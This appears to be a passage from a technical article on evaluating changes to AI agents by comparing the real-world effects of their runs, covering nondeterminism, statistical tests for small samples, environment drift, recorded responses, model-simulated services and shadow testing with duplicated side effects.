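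When a model writes the conditions, they tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions.

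In the results Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, about 90% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. Running each program on one known valid solution would have exposed them. Equivalence rules need a similar test. Before using a rule, a team can try it on pairs of effects that should match and pairs that differ in one important way, such as the recipient of a payment.

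Rules can also fail when the starting data changes. In a task from Ning and colleagues, an agent has to assign the project Plot B3 to a colleague without changing the project's status. One checking program had stored the original status, "Active". When the researchers changed the starting status to "Dormant", the program rejected a run that had correctly left the status alone and accepted one that had wrongly changed it to "Active". The program should have compared the final status with the one in that run's starting snapshot. Among the programs that made no mistakes with the original data, about 5% made a mistake after a change like this.

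Two end states can both be acceptable without being equivalent for every purpose. Suppose customers say they will take either a card refund or store credit, and the baseline always chooses the card while the candidate always chooses credit. Each run does what the customer asked, so a team checking for mistakes can treat the two as equivalent. The shop's accountants still need to distinguish them, because a card refund takes money out of the bank immediately, while store credit leaves the shop owing the customer.

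## Separating a changed agent from run-to-run variation

In the refund example, run A sent the money to the customer's card and run B issued store credit. If run A came from the baseline and run B from the candidate, the candidate may be more likely to issue store credit, or both versions may issue it occasionally. One pair of runs can't show which. The team also needs to know how often an unchanged agent's effects differ between runs. It can measure this with a same-version comparison, which runs one version on the same task several times and compares the effects.

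### Why an unchanged agent varies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

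Setting a model's temperature to 0 often doesn't make its answers repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

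The differences start with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

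The engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. A team that runs its own model can accept the slowdown, but a team that rents one is limited to what the provider offers.

Tools can also make runs vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists tool execution and timing among the possible causes but does not measure how much either contributes. If a search times out in one run but not in another, the agent gets different information and may act differently.

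Small differences between runs can grow, because each new token depends on all the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched a whole folder and solved the task. Two runs can't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, since the agent made many more choices afterwards. Testing that would require restarting the agent many times from each wording.

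### How much runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which makes 12 set-ups. They ran each set-up ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the spread, and it could change the agent being tested. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at 0. It makes more sense to test an agent at the settings its users will get.

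Individual tasks vary much more than the total score. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would solve about 37% in some attempts and fail them in others.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) contains an accidental same-version comparison. The paper tested a chain of agents for diagnosing rare diseases, removing one agent at a time to see what it contributed. The removed agents came after the one that ranks the possible diseases, so they couldn't affect the ranking. But the share of the 624 patients whose correct disease ranked first moved by as much as 2.4 points, because each test reran the ranking agent. A reader who didn't know the order of the agents might have concluded that one of the removed agents had been making the ranking worse.

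Run-to-run variation can also be small. In *MemCode* (2026), scores from six repeats of a 1,540-question test at temperature 0 differed by no more than 0.84 points. But those questions were about past conversations, and an agent that changes records has more ways to vary between runs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured which parts of a run vary. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. The final messages matched exactly in less than 5% of pairs of runs.

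The gap between tools and arguments comes partly from how Yagubyan measured them. If one run makes an extra lookup at the start, it counts as a single insertion in the tool score. But the argument score compares calls by position, so every later call can look different. Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, which isn't surprising because the tasks averaged only two or three calls.

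Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign" because it didn't predict whether a run succeeded. Assuming this would be risky when comparing effects, because the amount and recipient of a refund are arguments. Two runs can call the same refund tool and pay different people.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) directly compares the effects of runs by agents that place medical orders. Raising the temperature from near 0 to a normal setting increased the share of pairs of runs whose effects differed from 8% to 29% with a Qwen model and from 33% to 78% with a Llama model. In each of three groups of five runs, the Qwen agent placed a referral in four of the five runs. In the remaining run, it sent a malformed request and repeated the mistake, so the patient got no referral.

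The grader can vary as well. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across three complete repeats. When a model graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4's transcripts three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. Three repeats give only rough figures, but a team that uses a language model to decide whether two effects are equivalent should give it the same pair several times to see how often its verdict changes.

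### What a fixed seed guarantees

A seed is a number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. Some model providers let developers set one but don't guarantee identical results. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the results as "(mostly) deterministic", and the company warns elsewhere that "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI also returns a fingerprint that changes when it updates its servers. A developer can use this to detect an update, but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the developer can't go back to the earlier configuration. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, says that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

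Run-to-run variation can be large. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending a provider the same request 50 times with the same seed, asking for a program that describes a small environment. The first three replies each contained a different program, and only 18 of the 50 were fully correct.

A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose a model picks "card" whenever the draw is below the probability of "card", and the draw is 0.7000. If rounding makes the probability 0.7001 in one run and 0.6999 in another, the model picks "card" only in the first. Developers may also soon lose the option to set a seed. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one.

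Even a seed that made runs perfectly repeatable would be of limited use for comparing versions. A new prompt changes the probabilities from the first token, so the same random draws no longer lead to the same choices. Running one version 20 times with the same seed would also show the team only one of the agent's possible behaviours, and not how common it is. Seeds are more useful for reproducing a failure in order to study it.

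### Diffy's two copies of the old version

A web service's responses may contain timestamps, random values or live data, so two copies of the same code can give different answers. X's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends each request to three running copies of a service:

- the candidate, which runs the new code
- the primary, which runs the last version known to be good
- the secondary, which runs the same code as the primary.

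The primary and the secondary run the same code, so any difference between them must be noise, while a difference between the candidate and the primary may be a bug.

Diffy counts how often each kind of difference occurs over many requests. If the candidate differs from the primary about as often as the secondary does, Diffy ignores the difference. Checking one request at a time would raise too many false alarms. Suppose each response includes a value that is true or false at random. The primary and secondary match half the time, and in half of those cases the candidate has the other value. A tool that ignored a difference only when the two old copies also differed would raise a false alarm on 25% of requests.

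This rule can miss a real change. Suppose the new code always returns true. The two old copies still disagree on 50% of requests, and the new code also disagrees with the primary on 50%, so Diffy flags nothing. It can't detect that the value has stopped varying, because it runs only one copy of the new code.

An agent team should therefore run both versions repeatedly. With ten runs of each on one task, it can form 45 pairs of baseline runs, 45 pairs of candidate runs and 100 cross-version pairs. It can then count how often the runs in each kind of pair differ, under its equivalence rules, in the whole set of effects or in one field such as the refund method. Alternating the versions also helps, because a provider can update a model without telling anyone. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) ran the methods it compared on the same day for this reason.

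The share of pairs of runs that disagree is a better measure than the share of tasks on which any two runs disagree, because the latter grows with the number of runs. If an agent does something unusual in 5% of its runs on a task, 9.5% of pairs will disagree on average, however many runs the team makes. But the chance of seeing at least one disagreement is 23% with five runs and 64% with 20.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

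Suppose the two versions handle the refund request with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to card | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Store credit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No refund | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Two baseline runs agree if both refund the card (0.7² = 0.49), both issue credit (0.2² = 0.04) or both do nothing (0.1² = 0.01), so they agree in 54% of pairs and disagree in 46%. By the same calculation, two candidate runs disagree in 56% of pairs. A baseline run and a candidate run agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48, so they disagree in 52% of pairs.

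Diffy would compare the cross-version rate of 52% with the baseline's same-version rate of 46% and find a six-point gap. Most of that gap arises because the candidate varies more between runs than the baseline does. The average of the two same-version rates is 51%, only one point below the cross-version rate.

This excess has a simple meaning. If the baseline produces outcome i with probability pᵢ and the candidate with probability qᵢ, the three disagreement rates are 1 − Σpᵢ², 1 − Σqᵢ² and 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

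excess = ½Σpᵢ² + ½Σqᵢ² − Σpᵢqᵢ = ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The excess is half the sum of the squared differences in probability. In the example, the differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so the excess is ½ × (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.01. It is zero only if each outcome has the same probability in both versions. The excess also reveals the change that Diffy missed. Two runs of the old code differ 50% of the time and two runs of the new code never do, so the average is 25% and the excess is 25 points.

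*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this measure, called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square equals twice the excess if two runs can only count as identical or different. It also allows for partial similarity, so two refunds that differ only in a note could count as nearly the same. The paper uses it to compare an agent's sequences of actions before and after rewording a task, but a team could apply it to effects.

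The excess is a weak signal of small changes because squaring a small fraction makes it much smaller. Here two probabilities moved by ten points and the excess was one point. With ten runs of each version, chance could easily produce a larger excess or a negative one.

The 190 pairs in the earlier example also come from only 20 runs, so a test that treated them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence for a difference. A permutation test avoids this. The team shuffles the labels "baseline" and "candidate" among the 20 runs, recalculates the excess, and repeats this thousands of times. If few shuffles give an excess as large as the original, the versions probably differ.

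Disagreement rates are most useful when nobody knows in advance what might have changed. If the team has a particular outcome in mind, such as store credit, comparing how often each version produces that outcome is better.

### Rare harm

Suppose the candidate refunds the wrong customer in 3 of 10 runs and the baseline does so in 0 of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split this uneven would be by chance alone. If the version made no difference, the three bad runs would be equally likely to be any 3 of the 20. There are 1,140 ways to choose them, and in 120 of these all three belong to the candidate, a probability of 10.5%. A two-sided test also counts the opposite case, in which all three belong to the baseline, so p = 0.21. By the usual standard of 0.05, this is not good evidence that the candidate is worse.

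If the same rates continue for 20 runs of each version, the result is 6 against 0, and p falls to 0.02. Large changes take far fewer runs to detect. If the baseline always refunds the card and the candidate never does, four runs of each give p = 0.03.

With a p-value of 0.21, the baseline may have the same fault, which by chance didn't appear in its ten runs. That doesn't make the three wrong refunds acceptable. Somebody should look into even one wrong refund, whichever version made it.

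A small set of runs without harm is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent does no harm in 20 runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A harm that occurs in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in 20. A team needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change the team wants to detect, the risk of a false alarm it will accept and the risk of missing a real change it will accept. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. The team accepts a 5% risk of raising an alarm when nothing has got worse, and wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall. The corresponding standard normal values are 1.645 for the 5% risk and 1.282 for the 90% chance.

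If the team only wants to know whether the candidate is below a fixed standard of 90%, it needs

n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 101

runs. But when it compares the candidate with a baseline, it usually has to estimate the baseline's success rate as well. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for this case:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214

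Each version needs this many runs, so the comparison takes about 428 in total. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, that would cost roughly $2,100 to $6,400 for one task. Detecting a smaller change would cost much more. A fall from 90% to 85%, for example, would take about 745 runs per version to detect.

In the refund example, the candidate fails to make a refund 20% of the time instead of 10%. A team would need about 214 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably, the same number as for the fall from 90% to 80%.

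A benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs fewer runs of each task, because the team only has to compare total scores. Bjarnason and colleagues used the typical variation they had measured to calculate how many times to run all of SWE-bench Verified. Each version of the agent needs nine complete evaluations, or 4,500 runs, for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. A one-point improvement takes 36 evaluations of each version. With only one evaluation each, two identical agents would differ by three points or more about 16% of the time.

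A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj uses one that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To decide whether an agent's success rate is 90% or 80%, the team keeps a running score that falls by 0.118 with each success and rises by 0.693 with each failure. The team stops and accepts the agent if the score reaches −2.25, or reports a decline if it reaches 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and each failure cancels out about six successes.

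According to Bhardwaj, this test needs 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%, although the paper's own formulas put both figures at about 54. All of these are well below 101. The stopping rule has to be part of the design, because a team that calculates an ordinary p-value after every run and stops when it drops below 0.05 will have a false alarm rate far above 5%.

### Twenty runs of every task

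Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, whose harness checks the records an agent leaves behind. Three measures summarize the results. Pass@1 is the share of all runs that succeeded, pass@20 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the 20 runs succeeded, and pass^20 is the share of tasks on which all 20 did.

GPT-5.4 had the highest pass@1, at 65.36%. Its pass@20 was 91.12%, but its pass^20 was only 25.25%. Converting the percentages into numbers of tasks shows how differently models with similar averages can behave:

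| Model | Pass@1 | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 152 | 285 | 70 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 80 | 411 | 16 |

An unchanged agent could pass a task on one run and fail it on another. This was true of about two-thirds of the tasks for GPT-5.4, 56% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81% for Kimi-K2.6. These figures understate how often the side effects differ, because two runs with the same grade can leave different records.

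Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 are almost tied on pass@1. But Opus passed 70 tasks on every run and Kimi only 16, while Kimi passed at least once on 72 more tasks than Opus did. A team that compared only the averages would think switching models made no difference.

"Never" and "always" describe only these 20 runs. An agent that passes a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never passing it in 20 attempts, and one that passes it 98% of the time has a 33% chance of failing at least once.

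Microsoft also read the transcripts of the failed runs and put each run into one category. These are the average shares:

- In 77.5%, a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent didn't recover.
- In 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, such as updating the wrong record.
- In 7.9%, the agent's reply was incomplete, contradictory or premature.
- In 2.5%, the agent looked things up but never tried to make the required change.

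These categories describe what went wrong rather than what the run changed. An agent that tries to update a booking, gets an error and gives up falls into the 77.5%, while one that never tries falls into the 2.5%. Both may leave the booking unchanged, so comparing their effects may show no difference.

### Many tasks and many fields

A team that compares two identical versions on all 507 tasks and flags every task with a p-value below 0.05 could get about 25 false alarms. If it also tests every field of every record separately, it could get hundreds.

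One remedy is the Holm correction, which both Bhardwaj and *Same Patient, Different Order* use. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest. With 507 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/507, or about 0.0001, the next below 0.05/506, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it requires much stronger evidence. With 20 runs of each version, a result of 6 against 0 on one task would no longer count, and the team would need 12 against 0.

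A team can keep more of its ability to detect changes by testing fewer outcomes. It can choose a few important ones in advance, such as payments to the wrong person, or use one set of runs to look for differences and a fresh set to test only the differences it found.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) used such a plan to compare an agent that had edited itself with the unedited version. The researchers fixed the tests in advance, used 48 seeds per task that no earlier evaluation had used, and limited the chance of any false alarm across the whole plan to about 10%. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unedited one 41.6%. The 95% interval for the improvement was 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points.

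The researchers also treated each task, not each run, as one observation. This matters because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. GPT-5.4 passed 128 ThinkingBox tasks 20 times in a row. If every task were equally hard for it, the chance of doing this on a given task would be about 1 in 5,000, and it would probably not have done it on any.

Suppose a team runs each version 20 times on each of ten tasks. The baseline never fails, and the candidate fails every run of just one task. If each run counts as an observation, the candidate failed 20 of 200 and the baseline none, which gives a p-value of about one in a million. The candidate has clearly changed on that task. But the team can't conclude that it will fail 10% of all similar tasks, because all the failures come from a single task. If each task counts as one observation instead, the average difference in failure rate is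 10 percentage points with a standard error of 10 points, which is compatible with almost no difference on other tasks.

Whether to analyze runs or tasks depends on what the ten tasks represent. If they are all the agent will ever do, the team can count runs. If they are a sample of what users might ask, the team should calculate the difference for each task and then see how much those differences vary. Researchers don't always do this. *Same Patient, Different Order*, for example, treats its groups of tasks as independent in its tests, while acknowledging that they aren't.

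### AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay packages many of these methods as a tool for developers. Its most useful feature may be that it can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 79% to 96%, so AgentAssay does not pass it. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is also 90%, but the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

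AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions is flawed because it reports a decline only if the p-value is low enough and the observed difference is at least as large as the smallest one the team cares about. If that threshold is 10 points and the true decline is exactly 10 points, chance will make the observed decline smaller than 10 points about half the time. The tool will therefore miss about half of such declines however many runs the team makes, although Bhardwaj's formula is meant to catch 90% of them. A team could fix this by dropping the second condition or by setting its threshold well below the decline it wants to catch.

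To reduce the number of runs needed, AgentAssay also gives each run a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers. These include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions.

All of these numbers come from the transcript, so the method can miss a harmful change in effects or flag a harmless change in style. Two runs that make the same number of calls can have identical fingerprints even if one refunds Ana and the other refunds Ben. If a new version writes longer answers but makes exactly the same changes, its fingerprint will differ.

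Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes, while tests of the success rate had 0%. But the success rate was 100% for every model and task, so there was no decline to detect. The paper also doesn't describe any deliberate change to the agents, which makes the 86% hard to interpret. If both sets of runs came from the same version, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

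The reported savings need similar caution. The sequential test always stopped after 22 runs instead of a fixed 100 because no run failed. An agent that sometimes fails will need more. The full system reduced the cost by 100% by analysing existing transcripts instead of running anything. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can't test a new version, which has no transcripts until somebody runs it.

A team could keep the statistical idea but build the fingerprint from side effects. For a shop's agent, the numbers might be how many refunds it made, their total value, how many were issued as store credit and how many emails it sent. The test would then respond to changes in what the agent did to the shop's records and customers.

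## Holding the environment constant across runs

Environment drift can look like a change in the agent, even in a statistical test. If a hotel sells out after ten baseline runs have each made a booking, ten candidate runs will make none. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.00001, but the two agent versions could still be identical. A team has to keep the environment the same for both versions or make sure any changes affect both equally.

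### What can change between runs

Almost everything around an agent can drift:

| What changes | How it can create a false difference | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | The last room sells between two runs | Restore the same records |
| Websites | A redesign moves the "cancel" button | Use a copy of the site |
| Tool descriptions | A new sentence tells the agent to check the policy first | Store the descriptions with the test |
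| Permissions | The candidate's login has expired | Give both versions new logins with equal rights |
| The clock | A 30-day return period ends overnight | Simulate the same date |
| Rate limits | The baseline uses up the hourly quota | Give each version its own quota |
| Simulated users | The "customer" volunteers a detail in only one run | Fix the user model and its instructions, and repeat the runs |
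| Agent harness | An update drops earlier messages | Use the same version of the harness |
| Model | The provider updates it without changing its name | Alternate between baseline and candidate |

A team comparing two prompts also has to keep the harness and the model constant, even though they belong to the agent rather than its environment. *Harness regressions are not model regressions* (Bob, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced problems with its coding agent, Claude Code, to three bugs in the harness. One came from an update that should have cleared the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn, so the agent seemed forgetful although the model was fine. A team that had changed its own prompt that week could easily have blamed that change.

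Data can cause the same confusion. sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026) summarizes an incident at Netflix in which a manual fix corrupted a data feed and emptied the records of some titles. Netflix's canaries, which test new code by sending it part of the live traffic, did not detect the problem because no code had changed.

Benchmark tasks can also change. Anthropic's corrections to τ²-bench's airline tasks added 15 points to Claude Opus 4.1's score. A team that tested its baseline before the corrections and its candidate afterwards could have mistaken that gain for an improvement in the candidate. *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026) uses Terminal-Bench, a test for coding agents, to show that the computer's processing power and memory also affect results.

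### Snapshots and replicas

The most thorough remedy is to restore the same snapshot before every run, which requires control over everything the agent can change. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic who had advised a startup whose agent repaired faults in server clusters. The startup hoped for a shortcut to building a test environment, but Buleandra said that "everybody is doing the hard thing." The startup had to simulate a cluster, fill it with realistic data, reproduce typical faults and make the whole system rewindable.

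Restoring a snapshot resets only what the snapshot contains. If a team restores a travel database after three months, "next week's" flights will all have left unless the team also sets back the clock. Saved logins may have expired too. To test a reset, a team can take a snapshot, run an agent, reset the environment and take a second snapshot. Any difference between the two snapshots is something the reset missed.

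A team can build replicas of services it doesn't own, as *Agent-Diff* did for Slack and Google Calendar. A replica stays the same until the team updates it, so if an airline changes its cancellation rules in June, a replica built in January will still apply the old ones.

### Recorded responses

Recording a service's responses takes less work than rebuilding the service. NSHipster's *Replay* (2025) traces the practice to VCR, a Ruby tool that Myron Marston created in 2010. The first test contacts the real service and saves its responses. Later tests receive the saved responses, so they run quickly and don't fail when the service is down.

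This works for ordinary programs because they usually send the same requests every time. An agent may not. Suppose the baseline handles the quiet-room task by looking up the booking and adding the request, which leaves two responses in the recording. The candidate reads the hotel's policy first, and the recording has no response to that. The test environment then has three poor options:

- It can return an error, but the real service would have answered, so the candidate has to deal with a failure that the test created.
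- It can return the most similar response it has, which may be wrong.
- It can pass the request to the live service, which brings back the drift that the recording was supposed to remove.

Even a request that matches the recording can get an outdated response, because the recording doesn't include changes the candidate makes. Suppose the candidate looks up the booking, adds the special request and then looks up the booking again to check. The only recorded lookup dates from before the change, so the special requests field still appears empty. A careful agent would conclude that the change had failed and try again. The team would then see a duplicate change and blame the candidate, although the recording caused it.

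The longer a run is, the more likely the candidate is to make a call that isn't in the recording. If each call has a 90% chance of matching a recorded one, all the calls in a seven-call run will match only 48% of the time. Discarding runs with mismatches would bias the comparison, because the remaining runs are those in which the candidate behaved most like the baseline. Even the baseline may not match its own recording when it is run again, since unchanged agents often vary the arguments of their calls.

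A request that doesn't match anything in the recording can still be informative. Speedscale, which sells software for replaying traffic, checks whether a service's outgoing requests match the recorded ones. If a candidate tries to make a refund that the baseline never made, the team can see the attempt without paying anyone, but they can't tell what the candidate would have done next.

### Language models as simulated environments

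A language model can respond to any request, including one that no recording contains, so some researchers use a model to simulate the service. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

Liu and colleagues began with 191 simulated services that were ordinary programs, such as a fund management system and a login system. An agent based on GPT-4o mini used the services, and a program recorded the state before and after each tool call. From these records, they chose 400 calls to 167 services. Of these calls, 20 failed, 80 succeeded without changing anything, and 300 made between 1 and 12 changes each.

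For each call, a model received the earlier state, the call and the tool's source code. It had to predict the tool's response and list the changes to the state. A program then applied those changes to the earlier state and compared the result with the actual new state. This is easier than simulating a whole run, where the model would also have to keep track of the effects of earlier calls.

The seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never invented a change when there was none. They did much worse when something had to change:

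| Changes made by the call | Share of states predicted correctly (worst to best model) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

Scores recover slightly in the last row because some of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Across all 300 calls that changed something, the models predicted 10% to 23% of the states correctly. Their overall scores of 32.5% to 42.3% overstate how well they predict changes, since always predicting "no change" would have scored 25%.

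The responses were often right even when the state was wrong. On calls that made five changes, the model GLM-5 predicted 90% of the responses word for word but only 2% of the states. Liu and colleagues also looked at all calls with three or more changes where a model predicted the wrong state. For four of the seven models, the response was still perfect in 50% to 64% of these cases, so an agent using the simulated service would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

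One call checks a one-time login code and updates five fields. Six of the seven models gave the correct response, but none predicted the correct state. GPT-5.4 listed no changes. A Qwen model found all five fields but got the time of the check wrong by 34 seconds. It couldn't have worked out the exact time from the source code, and many teams would ignore such a difference. Values like this appear in about a quarter of the wrong predictions for calls with three or more changes, so the exact comparison partly explains the low scores.

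Other errors would matter to almost any team. When a call with three or more changes should have created something new, such as a log entry for returned equipment, the models left it out in 68% to 79% of their wrong predictions. The models ran without extended reasoning, so they might do better with it, and newer models may do better still. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for this job, which reached 45.3% overall but only 2% on calls with five changes.

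Such a simulator is risky for comparing runs even if it is usually right. It can make a mistake in one run and not in another, so two identical agents would appear to have different effects. Having a language model write the service as a program is safer because the program applies the same rules in every run. The services in EnvSimBench came from EnvScaler, a system that generates such programs automatically.

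### Alternating runs on live systems

If a team can't copy a service, it can run both versions of the agent on the live service at about the same time. Suppose a website changes its layout at noon, and both versions' success rates fall from 90% to 60%. If all the baseline runs are in the morning and all the candidate runs are in the afternoon, the candidate will seem to be 30 points worse. If the versions alternate throughout the day, both will succeed about 75% of the time.

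The order within each pair of runs should be random. If one version always goes first, it may always get the last hotel room. A permutation test should follow the same design, swapping the labels "baseline" and "candidate" only within pairs, so that it never compares a morning run with an afternoon run.

Running both versions at the same time gives the environment less time to change, but makes the agents more likely to interfere with each other. Two agents that share an account can use up each other's rate limit or overwrite each other's changes. Separate accounts prevent this, but the agents can still compete to book the same room.

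A team can also check for drift after the runs. Netflix's *Migrate mission-critical traffic at scale without downtime* describes comparing an old and a new version of a service whose responses depend on data from other services. The engineers record a version number or checksum for all the data behind each response. If two responses differ and their data did too, the engineers discard the mismatch. An agent team could record the same information about the data each run reads. It should rerun mismatched pairs whose data differed instead of discarding them, because new data can expose a real fault. If the candidate handles sold-out hotels badly, the problem will appear only when a hotel sells out.

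Netflix also runs old and new versions at the same time on different customers. Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel, in *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, describe how engineers replaced the system behind the company's mobile apps. The engineers first split 1 million users between the old system and the new one. The results suggested that the new system made more mistakes, but the measures were so broad that the causes were hard to find.

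Later, Shin and colleagues used a "sticky canary", in which each customer stays with one version for the whole experiment. According to a Netflix talk published by InfoQ, the company's ordinary canaries assign each request separately. An agent needs a sticky canary because a customer's second message has to reach the version that answered the first. Mistakes in these experiments affect real customers, so they started with a small number of users for an hour at a time, and the system automatically stopped a trial if it detected harm.

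### Duplicated payments and messages

When different customers use the baseline and candidate versions, some of the differences come from the customers. Shadow testing avoids this by sending a copy of each live request to the candidate. The customer sees only the baseline's response, and the team compares the two responses.

Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* lists "Zero impact to production environment" among the advantages, which is true only if the candidate can't change anything real. Suppose both versions receive a customer's request for a $50 refund. If the baseline refunds $50 and then the candidate does too, the customer sees one reply but gets $100. HelpMeTest's *Shadow Testing* warns that a copied request can also send an email or write to a database twice.

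Idempotency keys don't solve this problem. If the two versions use different keys, the payment service will carry out both refunds. If they use the same key, it will ignore the second refund, and the team won't find out what effect that refund would have had.

HelpMeTest suggests copying only requests that read data. This suits web services, where the type of request usually shows whether it will change something. But an agent receives messages in ordinary language, and nobody knows in advance whether it will respond by looking something up or making a payment. The team could let the candidate's lookups through and block its changes, but later lookups would show the old data, as they do with recorded responses.

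A better solution is to give the candidate its own copy of the data. Speedscale recommends this, along with controlling which other services the candidate can reach. An article from USENIX (2019) suggests putting the test system on a separate network so that test traffic can't leak into the real one, but warns that running a second system is expensive.

Netflix treats requests differently depending on their side effects. Shin and colleagues replayed only idempotent requests, which can be repeated without further effect. The replays revealed differences such as a missing identifier and an accented letter encoded differently. For requests that change data, they used sticky canaries, where only one version handles each request. They also wanted a safeguard against engineers accidentally replaying the wrong kind of request. In *Stress Free Change Validation at Netflix*, Fernandez-Ivern describes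 a tool that sends identical requests to two versions of a service, and promises control over only "(some) side effects".

Netflix describes how to replay requests that change data. Each version needs its own database, identical at the start, and the replay must include every type of request that affects the state. The engineers then compare the resulting states as well as the responses. This is close to comparing the effects of two agents, but it is difficult enough that Netflix generally uses other methods for systems that handle such requests.

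Agents add another difficulty, because the user's replies depend on what the agent says. If the baseline asks for a booking reference and the candidate asks for a surname, the customer will reply with a booking reference, which the candidate didn't ask for. Shadow testing is therefore most useful when a user describes the whole task in one message.

The databases also diverge over time. If the baseline grants a refund on Monday and the candidate refuses it, the customer may write on Tuesday to ask when the money will arrive, but the candidate's database will contain no refund. Copying the current production data to the candidate before each task prevents this.

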